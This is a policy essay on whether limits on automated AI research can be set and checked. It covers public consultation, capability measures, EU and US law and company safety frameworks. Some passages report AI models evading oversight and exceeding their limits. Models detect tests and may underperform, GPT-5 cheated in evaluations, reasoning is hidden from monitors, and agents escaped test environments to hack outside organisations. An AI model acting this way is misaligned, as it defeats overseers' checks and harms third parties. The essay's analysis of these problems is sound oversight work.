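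Other interviewees worried that a limit set too early might block useful work and that one set too late would not help. Some doubted that anyone could enforce a limit without very intrusive surveillance. Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often before the interviewer had mentioned transparency. The most common suggestions were to make companies report how far they have automated their research and to give outsiders more information about the models companies use internally. Such reports would help a regulator decide where to set a limit, but they would not stop a company that reported honestly and carried on.

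A committee's choice of witnesses could strongly affect what it hears. Researchers at the leading companies regularly discussed runaway AI progress with colleagues, and most thought the route to automated research was fairly clear. Academics were more sceptical, and one said that raising the idea risked ridicule as "a bit of a crackpot". Academics are also more independent than company researchers, whose employers gain from high expectations, but they have less contact with the newest systems and don't see the companies' unpublished results. A committee would need to hear from both groups and ask each what evidence would change their minds, as Field and colleagues did.

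One author alone identified the themes in the transcripts, and the team used Claude to classify interviewees' positions for its charts. The exact split of opinion is therefore less reliable than the account of interviewees' arguments.

### Is consultation only for show?

Right To Life UK accuses the HFEA of ignoring its own consultation. It quotes the Canadian bioethicist Françoise Baylis, who called an earlier one "an exercise in strategic public relations". The HFEA did include the proposal on regulations among its 15 recommendations to the government, despite the public replies. It had good reason not to count those replies as votes. But it also classed opposition to embryo research as outside the consultation's remit and left it out of the analysis, so thousands of people got no answer to the point they most wanted to make.

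The HFEA could have said at the start that the consultation would not reconsider whether embryo research should exist. A committee on AI limits will face the same choice. If ministers have already decided that frontier research will continue, asking the public whether it should is likely to cause resentment when ministers disregard the answer.

Organisers can also influence the result through the options and materials they provide. Right To Life UK complains that the HFEA argued for change without presenting the other side and left its most controversial questions until the end. Stories make a distant policy easier to imagine, but they carry a similar risk because listeners may side with the more likeable character. In one of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' fictional audio stories, a father and daughter disagree about embryo research and their Christian faith. In another, a woman and her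 aunt, a doctor, discuss new research into repeated miscarriage.

The usual safeguard is an oversight group with varied members. Nuffield's includes a consultant on faith and several scientists. One of the scientists, Peter Rugg-Gunn, is also scientific lead of the initiative that co-funded the 2023 dialogue. Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Reviewing the 14-day rule project FAQs* names Wellcome, a large funder of medical research, as the source of the project's main grant. Wellcome also funds Rugg-Gunn's initiative, and it told the HFEA that it favoured a more flexible law. None of this proves that the findings are biased, but critics could allege bias, and they would have a stronger case against a panel on AI limits that an AI company paid for.

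A third criticism is that people's opinions are too unstable to guide a lasting rule. A citizens' jury on assisted dying, which Hopkins Van Mil ran for the Nuffield Council, provides a little evidence on this. *Citizens’ jury that backed assisted suicide law not “impartial”, campaigners warn*, from the anti-abortion group SPUC, reports that 17 of the 28 jurors who took part in the final vote had supported a change in the law at the start. After 24 hours of evidence over eight weeks, 20 were in favour, 7 were against and one was undecided, as Hopkins Van Mil's *Citizens' Jury exploring public views on assisted dying* also records. Opponents objected to how the organisers had selected the jury. An initial majority in favour of change is not a sign of bias if the public leans the same way, which a survey can check.

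The small overall shift suggests that jurors did not simply adopt whatever they heard last, although several could have switched sides and cancelled each other out. But most adults already have some view on assisted dying. Few had heard of the 14-day limit, and probably few have thought about where to stop automated AI research, so people's first answers on these subjects are more likely to change.

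There is little direct evidence that consultation makes people accept a decision. Both sides respected the Cambridge review board, and mitochondrial donation became legal after a long public discussion, but nobody can observe how people would have reacted to the same decisions without the board or the discussion. A panel on AI limits could at least test whether its members' views last by recording them before the first session, after the final one and again a year later.

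## Measurements: whether a limit on AI capability can be checked

If a citizens' panel sets a limit on AI research, an inspector needs a way to tell whether a company has reached it. The inspector could measure five things: the computation used to train a model, its results on tests of particular abilities, the length of task it can finish, how well it predicts text, and how much of a company's research AI carries out.

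### Training compute

An inspector can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each performs per second, the share of time they are busy and the length of the run. For example, 25,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and are busy 40% of the time would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 116 days. The developer knows most of these figures before training starts, but can test the finished model only after training ends.

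*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes two legal thresholds based on training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither threshold corresponds to a point at which models are known to become dangerous.

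The higher threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, already misses much of the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the figure covers later stages of training as well as the first. Outsiders had widely overestimated Anthropic's use of compute, so they cannot have been well placed to check it. Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cover more of its models.

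McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, guessed that methods new in 2026 cut the compute a developer needs to a third. If the same gain came every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, barely above the EU's threshold. Nesov also noted that McCandlish spoke only of "most" models, and thought that Anthropic's strongest models probably still exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

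Distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one, weakens a fixed limit on training operations in another way. A regulator who counts only the operations used to train the new model misses the larger run that trained the stronger one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. Distillation accounts for only part of the difference, since followers also copy methods that others have shown to work.

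Developers can also move computation from training to use. A model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts at a problem and keep the best one. None of this counts towards the training total. Chips also run much faster when they work with less precise numbers. Nesov puts the speedup at about 4.4 times on Nvidia's Rubin chips. A limit measured in operations therefore has to specify whether a low-precision operation counts the same as a high-precision one. Toh and Jain conclude that compute should set a minimum for how strictly a regulator treats a model, but not a maximum.

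### Capability evaluations

Testing the finished model comes closer to measuring the abilities people fear. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one design in which novices work through a simulation of key steps in a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, and testers compare their success rates. Many developers specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without enough safeguards.

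A model that passes a test for a dangerous ability has that ability, at least under the conditions of the test, but a failure shows only that the testers did not bring the ability out with the tools and time they had. Suppose a model fails 100 independent attempts at a cyberattack. The testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is no higher than about 3%, but an attacker who tried 1,000 times at that rate would still succeed about 30 times. The calculation also assumes that attackers use the testers' methods, but better prompts, extra software or further training could raise the success rate.

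The testers' access therefore matters a great deal. An older forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that evaluators with shallow access could easily miss abilities that users, with more time and newer techniques, would later find. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn off its safety filters. Even a thorough evaluation applies only to the version tested. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's downloadable models for less than $200. The public may therefore use a version that no evaluator has tested.

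Some models also detect when they are being tested, and might then behave unusually well or underperform on purpose. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. It judged this unlikely but found many cases of cheating, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading.

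That kind of check is becoming less dependable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, acknowledges that stronger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes when asked to. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* also reports that Anthropic's automated misalignment score, where lower is better, was 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 and 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. The larger model's better score is less reassuring because, as Kaplan notes, larger models are also better at noticing tests.

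### Time horizons

METR's time horizon puts results from many tasks on a single scale. METR first times skilled people on the tasks. AI models then attempt them, and METR fits a curve to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

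The pace of progress has also changed. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's previous revision, gave the old doubling time as seven months and the newer pace as tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. Its author expected progress to slow again in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure does not show a slowdown yet.

A limit such as "no model above 100 hours" would be very hard to enforce because individual estimates are so imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported a range of 5 to 66 hours for a single model. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, which is more than a year of progress at the current pace.

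Better measurement is possible but expensive. The tasks behind the original scale mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so they cannot distinguish between models that finish nearly all of them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists each attempt 50 replacement tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. This cost doubles each time the horizon does.

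Critics also doubt that the tasks represent real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that a computer can score all of them automatically, that few penalize mistakes, and that METR measured human completion times using a small, unrepresentative group. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI manages much shorter tasks in everyday research, and that the length of tasks it could manage at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correct answers are easy to verify. These are serious objections to using time horizons to forecast when AI will replace researchers. They matter less for a limit on automated AI research, because much of that research consists of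 programming and experiments with measurable results.

METR is independent in that its money comes mainly from private philanthropy, though AI companies give it free computing credits, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* Companies have so far competed for high scores, but under a limit they would want low ones. METR would then have to check routinely whether a model or its developer was hiding capabilities.

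### Perplexity and the argument over it

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing shared safety standards on perplexity. He wants developers to agree on limits based on this and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they reach a specified milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*). On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI could become (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

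To calculate the score, an evaluator gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token, or fragment, that came next. The score is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities, with the sign reversed. Researchers call it log-perplexity or pretraining loss (pretraining is the first stage of training). If the logarithms are natural, GPT-4's score of 0.91 means that it typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a score of 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of about 47%.

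Such a small difference in prediction can evidently come with a large difference in ability, which makes it hard to decide where to set a limit. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be. No one knows the lowest possible score either, since some of any text is unpredictable. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in score to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach that minimum.

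The measure has an advantage over compute because it reflects better pretraining algorithms as well as larger runs. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity, in a comment that thezvi quotes. But outsiders cannot yet check the measure. OpenAI's test text is a snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Microsoft could report a comparable score, 0.819, only because OpenAI let it use the same text and both companies divide text into tokens the same way. Anthropic's scores use different data and units, so only the shape of its curve is comparable with OpenAI's.

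Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcoming the disclosure but arguing that pretraining loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The best known is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems. Kaplan gave new evidence for this by comparing OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

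| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss indicates the least a model can probably do but not the most.

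Kaplan's other objections are about how developers would react. With very little effort, they could adjust training to make the score look worse without making the model less capable, as 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains. They would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Anthropic also worries that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

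The two companies disagree less than the headlines suggested. Pachocki had already listed as a weakness that the measure leaves out later training, and proposed using it with others. Kaplan would add a score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up research. A second measure would help detect manipulation, since a poor loss from an otherwise excellent model would look suspicious. But that mismatch wouldn't prove manipulation, because reinforcement learning also produces it, as o3 shows.

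### How much of the research AI does

A limit on automated AI research needs a measure of the research itself. Anthropic's figure for the share of work that Claude leads depends on how the company classifies tasks. Staff could lower that share without slowing the research by writing more detailed instructions, so that some of the work Claude leads would count as work it assists.

METR assessed how fast Anthropic's models were improving and estimated that the pace had doubled. The estimate rested partly on test scores that METR's researchers saw during 11 weeks inside the company. The scores covered every model Anthropic had built, including three unreleased ones better than anything available to the public. METR ruled out additional computing power as the explanation. New staff, new data or a single breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. According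 to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

This is the most thorough attempt so far, and it required inside access. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, observed that the acceleration is visible only when the unreleased models are included. Even with access, uncertainty remained. METR disclosed that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

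Working out the cause of a speed-up is probably the weakest step. OpenAI's progress in pretraining also accelerated steeply in 2026, but the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. The cause could determine whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold, the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic is exactly at the threshold if all of METR's doubling counts, but just short of it, at about 1.8 times, if only the 80% that METR attributes to AI counts. METR's margin of error is much wider than the gap between these two figures.

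### What happens during a two-year inquiry

The Warnock committee's inquiry took 24 months. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they would double about 6.7 times during an inquiry of that length, a roughly hundredfold increase. A horizon of 27 hours at an AI committee's first meeting would grow to about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work, by the time the committee reported.

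Suppose the committee began by proposing a limit at four times the current horizon, to leave a margin. Models would pass it after two doublings, or just over seven months, while the committee was still hearing evidence. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow about elevenfold over two years, and models would pass the limit after 14 months, still before the committee had finished its work.

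Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has equal steps, as a thermometer does, so a small rise in a score can reflect a large change in ability, and a large rise a small change. For example, a model that can complete tasks a hundred times longer is not necessarily a hundred times more capable. This matters more for a speed limit, which requires comparing the sizes of changes, than for a fixed threshold, which only requires ranking models correctly. But a fixed threshold doesn't help if every new model already exceeds it by the time it becomes law. A committee that wants a threshold would therefore have to recommend a method for setting the number and a body to keep it current.

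Limits on activities do not go out of date in this way. A ban on AI research without human supervision would mean much the same after the hundredfold increase as before it. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Like the embryo limit, that number does not need updating as the technology improves.

The difficulty of checking and the burden of complying do change. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can see whether it keeps the 14-day promise, which exempts safety work and lets the company decide what counts as safety. Supervision can also become nominal. If AI does a hundred times as much work between human checks, the supervisor may still approve everything but understand very little of it. A company also gives up more with each day of waiting as its models become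 more useful for research.

### Using a rough measure to start a review

The usual reply to all these criticisms is that a measure too crude for a ban may be good enough to trigger a review. A mistaken review does much less harm than a mistaken ban, so a regulator can tolerate many more false alarms and can use several measures, any one of which triggers a review.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that three measures each miss 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 20% of safe ones, and that their errors are independent. A rule that acts when any measure flags a model would miss 2.7% of the dangerous models but flag 49% of the safe ones. A government could not sensibly ban half of all safe models, but it might well review them, because few companies build frontier models. In practice the rule would miss more than 2.7% of dangerous models because the errors would overlap. For example,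 a model that deliberately underperformed could go undetected by two tests at once.

The measures could also apply at different times. Compute is the only one of the five that a regulator can know before training begins, so it suits a first check on large projects. Perplexity can be measured during pretraining, and capability evaluations can be run once the model is finished. An investigation like METR's could follow if a company's progress suddenly accelerated. This would have caught o3 even though its loss had barely changed.

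Even with a trigger, somebody needs the authority to act on the review's findings. METR investigated whether Anthropic had reached its own threshold, but Anthropic decided what the public could read and what to do next. A regulator would also need to decide beforehand which findings would stop a project, because even when a clear number triggers the review, people can still disagree about what counts as "dramatic acceleration".

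## The record of AI limits already in force

The European Union has banned some uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Article 5 of its AI Act initially prohibited eight practices, including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet to build recognition databases. A company that breaks one of these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

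### Bans with conditions

Most of these bans are narrower than a short summary suggests. Social scoring is illegal only if it leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the setting the data came from, so a bank can still score borrowers on their finances. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime from a personality profile alone, but they may use it to support a human judgement already based on facts about a crime. Employers and schools may not use AI to read emotions from people's faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

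Live facial recognition caused the longest argument. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban it in public places, but national governments wanted their police to keep it. The final law lets police use it to find missing people and trafficking victims, to prevent a terrorist attack or another specific threat to life, and to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. They normally need prior permission from a court or an independent authority.

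The European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on the bans two days after they began to apply. The guidelines are more than a hundred pages long and are not binding, since only the courts can settle what the Act means. Their examples are the most useful part. A call centre may not use AI to detect anger in its employees' voices, but it may use the same software on its customers. An employer may also use software that guesses workers' moods from the text of their emails, because text is not biometric data. Lawyers can work with these distinctions, but someone who has only heard that Europe bans emotion recognition at work would probably get several of them wrong.

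There is little public record of anyone enforcing the bans. Enforcement falls mainly to national authorities, and many governments were late in setting these up. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), those authorities and the Commission's AI Office started enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, eighteen months after the bans took effect. There may be few cases because the bans deter people, because nobody is looking for violations, or because few companies wanted to do these things anyway. Older laws also apply to some of the banned practices. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined the American firm Clearview AI €30.5 million under data protection law for collecting face images.

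### The nudification ban

EU legislators have since shown that they can add a ban quickly. "Nudification" apps use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported that global outrage led to a ban after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, produced such pictures at users' request early in 2026. The Commission had already proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments mainly to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) added the ban to that package, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* gives most of the later dates.

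| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus |
| Early 2026 | Grok's pictures cause outrage |
| March 2026 | MEPs put forward a ban in their amendments |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and national governments reach a political agreement |
| June 2026 | Parliament approves the text |
| 27 July 2026 | The amended law enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban begins to apply |

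The ban began to apply about nine months after the MEPs' amendments. Britain took six years to turn the Warnock committee's 14-day limit into law.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that make child sexual abuse material. One of the law's negotiators, Michael McNamara, called the result "an outright ban" in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, but a supplier breaks either ban only in one of two situations. The simpler one is when the system's intended purpose is to make such material, which is true of a typical nudification app and fairly easy to check.

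The other situation is that of general image generators such as Grok. A supplier breaks the law if the forbidden output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical changes and the supplier lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. If a generator refused direct requests for nude pictures but users found a phrase that got past the refusal, whether the supplier had broken the law would depend on how easily others could do the same, how good the safeguards were by current standards, and what the supplier did once people reported the problem. For the largest companies, the ban is therefore a standard applied case by case, and it is a bright-line rule only for the apps that nobody defends.

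Legislators also avoided restricting research. An explanatory passage in the regulation says that the prohibition "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. Where national law provides a defence, testers may try to make a model produce child sexual abuse material to check that it complies. The ban applies when a system reaches the market or an organisation uses it for the forbidden purpose. The Act's definition of a user excludes personal, non-professional activity, so a case such as a teenager making a fake nude of a classmate is a matter for the criminal law.

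The definition may also miss part of what caused the outrage. Many of the Grok pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear, and the regulation exempts partly nude pictures that leave the intimate parts covered. It also exempts cartoons and physically impossible bodies. Legislators had reasons for these exceptions, since a broader ban could have caught swimwear advertising, medical images and satire. But a victim might see little difference between a picture that breaks the law and one that is narrowly legal.

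*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the campaign network European Digital Rights, argued that legislators had rushed the bans and added them "through the wrong process", since the Act already has a procedure for reviewing Article 5. A regular review might have produced better definitions, though probably not within the year. The Omnibus offered a faster route because companies and governments badly wanted its other provisions. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems by 16 months for some uses and 12 for others.

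The nudification ban is good evidence that a legislature can act within a year when the harm is visible, hardly anyone defends the product, and the largest companies can comply by improving their filters. A limit on frontier research would have none of these advantages. It is too early to judge whether the ban works, because by 5 December it had been in force for only a few days.

### Duties for the most capable models

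The AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but it does not forbid anyone to build a model because of what it can do. The law presumes that a model above the Act's compute threshold poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI acting outside human control, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

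A developer that does all this may train and sell a model of any ability. British embryo law makes research a crime unless the regulator has licensed it, whereas the AI Act lets development go ahead unless the Commission intervenes. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand evaluations of a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission could in principle use these powers to stop a product, but the Act sets no measured level of danger at which it must use them.

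The EU's most detailed rules on dangerous capabilities are in a voluntary code of practice, which applies only to companies that agree to it. Developers who sign promise not to proceed with a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable, but they largely choose their own criteria for what is acceptable. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to make the code binding on everyone, on the grounds that such codes have "limited legal effect".

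So far, the Commission has used its new powers only to request information. In August 2026 it sent requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, described this as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. The questions were mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was also adding 38 staff to monitor companies and had opened a channel for whistleblowers.

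### Does the law reach inside the laboratory?

Companies often use a model internally well before they sell it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. If the Act did not apply during such periods, it would not cover much of the automated AI research that people now want to limit.

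The EU AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before a company puts it on the market or into service. The Act does not define scientific research, but one of its explanatory passages contrasts it with "product-oriented" research, which loses its exemption once the system is in service.

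Pistillo looks to EU chemicals law, which uses similar categories, for the difference between scientific research and product research. That law defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up a manufacturing process. By analogy, a company that trained a small model to study how deception arises would be doing scientific research, while one that used its best model to improve its next commercial model would be doing product research, which Article 2(6) would not protect.

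The argument is reasonable, but a court need not accept it. EU data protection law interprets scientific research much more broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. More basically, Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models", and a model that never leaves the company may not count as on the market. Pistillo argues that the Act can still cover some internal use but accepts that the question is open.

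Two incidents made AI limits urgent. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security tests. Claude was supposed to be in a simulation, but a configuration error at a testing partner had given it real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

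Some lawyers think the Act does not cover models that are still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gave a different answer in October. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, two companies could run the same dangerous test with equally poor safeguards, and the Act would apply only to the one whose model escaped.

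The Commission may have a stronger argument. Both companies already sell models that pose systemic risk, and Article 55 requires them to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to people familiar with the matter. This argument would make the companies responsible for careless testing even if nothing escaped, but they would still be free to do the research.

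Bloomberg also reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, or in January if the decision slipped. The Commission itself said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies, which had arrived on 24 November. It has imposed no penalty. A formal case could worsen relations with the United States, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

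The Act has already made companies tell officials more. Both developers briefed the Commission before they made the July incidents public. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had also reported to it a separate case in which the company's agents took over a German website. A Commission spokesman said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company will take, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*.

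### California and New York

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies that develop these models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using the models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

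The law lets companies choose the limits in their frameworks and requires them to keep to those limits, with a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. For the smallest company in this group, the maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

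The compute threshold creates another gap. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, which suggests that many of the year's leading models were not frontier models under California's definition. The company still has to publish a framework if any of its models exceeded the threshold, but the duties attached to individual models may not apply to those below it.

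New York came closer to a real prohibition. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden large developers to release a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Technology companies lobbied hard against the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this ban and brought the law largely into line with California's. From January 2027, developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. The ban would have been hard to apply, because a court would have had to decide what risk was unreasonable for a technology with almost no accident record. But it was the only part of either state's law that could have kept a model off the market as too dangerous.

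### Twenty other jurisdictions

Most governments regulate models that companies in other countries have built. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* surveyed laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to the end of July 2026. The sample includes the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, but not the United States or China. The survey found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 concerned a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome.

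The capability prohibitions are weaker than their number suggests. Only a fifth are legally binding, and ten of the 24 come from the United Arab Emirates, largely from statements of ethical principles. None of the 127 prohibitions specifies a measured level of capability at which it takes effect. The survey found one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

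Governments also express the same fear in incompatible ways. The United Arab Emirates says that AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a switch that can stop a system immediately. India wants human approval for critical actions. An AI agent that copied itself to another server without hurting or deceiving anyone could breach the New South Wales guidance but comply with the Emirati principle.

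Absolute bans, the strictest prohibitions, are the least likely to include a means of detecting violations, and 27 of the 39 specify none. Conditional bans include one more often because they tend to belong to regulatory systems that already have inspectors. Across all 127 prohibitions, 56% specify no means of detection, and most of the others rely on companies to monitor themselves or don't specify who should do the monitoring. Based on the survey's percentages, only about eight prohibitions specify an outside monitor.

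Only the EU and South Korea have binding, economy-wide laws that require companies supplying general-purpose AI to assess its risks. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests the models that companies choose to submit.

The survey's researchers coded what the documents require, so their results don't show whether anyone complies. A Japanese expert told them that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", which suggests that counting only binding law underestimates some governments' influence. The researchers also left out defence, where governments may have stricter rules that they do not publish. None of these jurisdictions has a frontier developer by the survey's definition, so neither omission is likely to hide a binding limit on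 commercial frontier research.

### How companies set their own thresholds

Developers themselves wrote the most specific limits on AI capabilities. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit. In a typical framework, the company names a dangerous ability, describes the level at which it would become a serious concern, and promises safeguards once a model reaches that level. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the company might promise not to release it without strong filters and better protection against theft. Some companies also promise to stop development if they cannot provide the safeguards.

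Several frameworks have thresholds for automated AI research, which hardly any law mentions. The table paraphrases the versions in force in late 2025.

| Company | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
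| Anthropic, lower level | The model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher |
| Anthropic, higher level | The model causes "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of progress |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress becomes substantially faster than its historical rate |

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is unusually concrete because it includes a number and a baseline year. The company said it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Terms such as "substantially faster" and "dramatic" leave a company to decide when it has crossed its own threshold.

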